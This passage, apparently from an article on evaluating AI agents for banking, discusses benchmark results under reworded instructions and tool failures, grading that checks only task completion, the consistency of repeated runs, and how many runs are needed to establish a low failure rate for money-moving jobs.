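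AgentCheck introduces one fault at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combined repetition, reworded instructions and tool failures across 1,280 runs on tasks such as booking travel and processing orders. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of its tasks with the original wording and 88.1% with heavier rewording, which added irrelevant details and corrections. Half the runs in each group had tool failures. The gap might be smaller for current models, but customers will always phrase requests in ways that developers didn't test.

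ReliabilityBench would be a poor test of payment safeguards by itself. Li notes that it and similar tests measure whether the agent completed the task, not whether a failed write call took effect. An agent that refunded a customer twice could therefore still pass. A test for payments should count every transfer and compare the final balances with the correct ones. Such a test would also reveal Bank-World's fee error, even though no tool failed.

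Repeated runs can show which jobs an agent does reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol made eight attempts at each of the 25 Bank-World tasks in which the user gives no further instructions, and fully passed 55% of them. If its chance of success were 55% on every task, it would pass all eight attempts on fewer than 1% of tasks. It did so on 8 of the 25, and never passed on 5 others. Sol also graded part of this work, but Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with its verdicts on 97.8% of these attempts.

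A bank might therefore automate the reliable tasks first, but eight passes are weak evidence for a job that moves money. An agent that fails 31% of the time has a 5% chance of passing eight times in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 3,000 runs with no failures.
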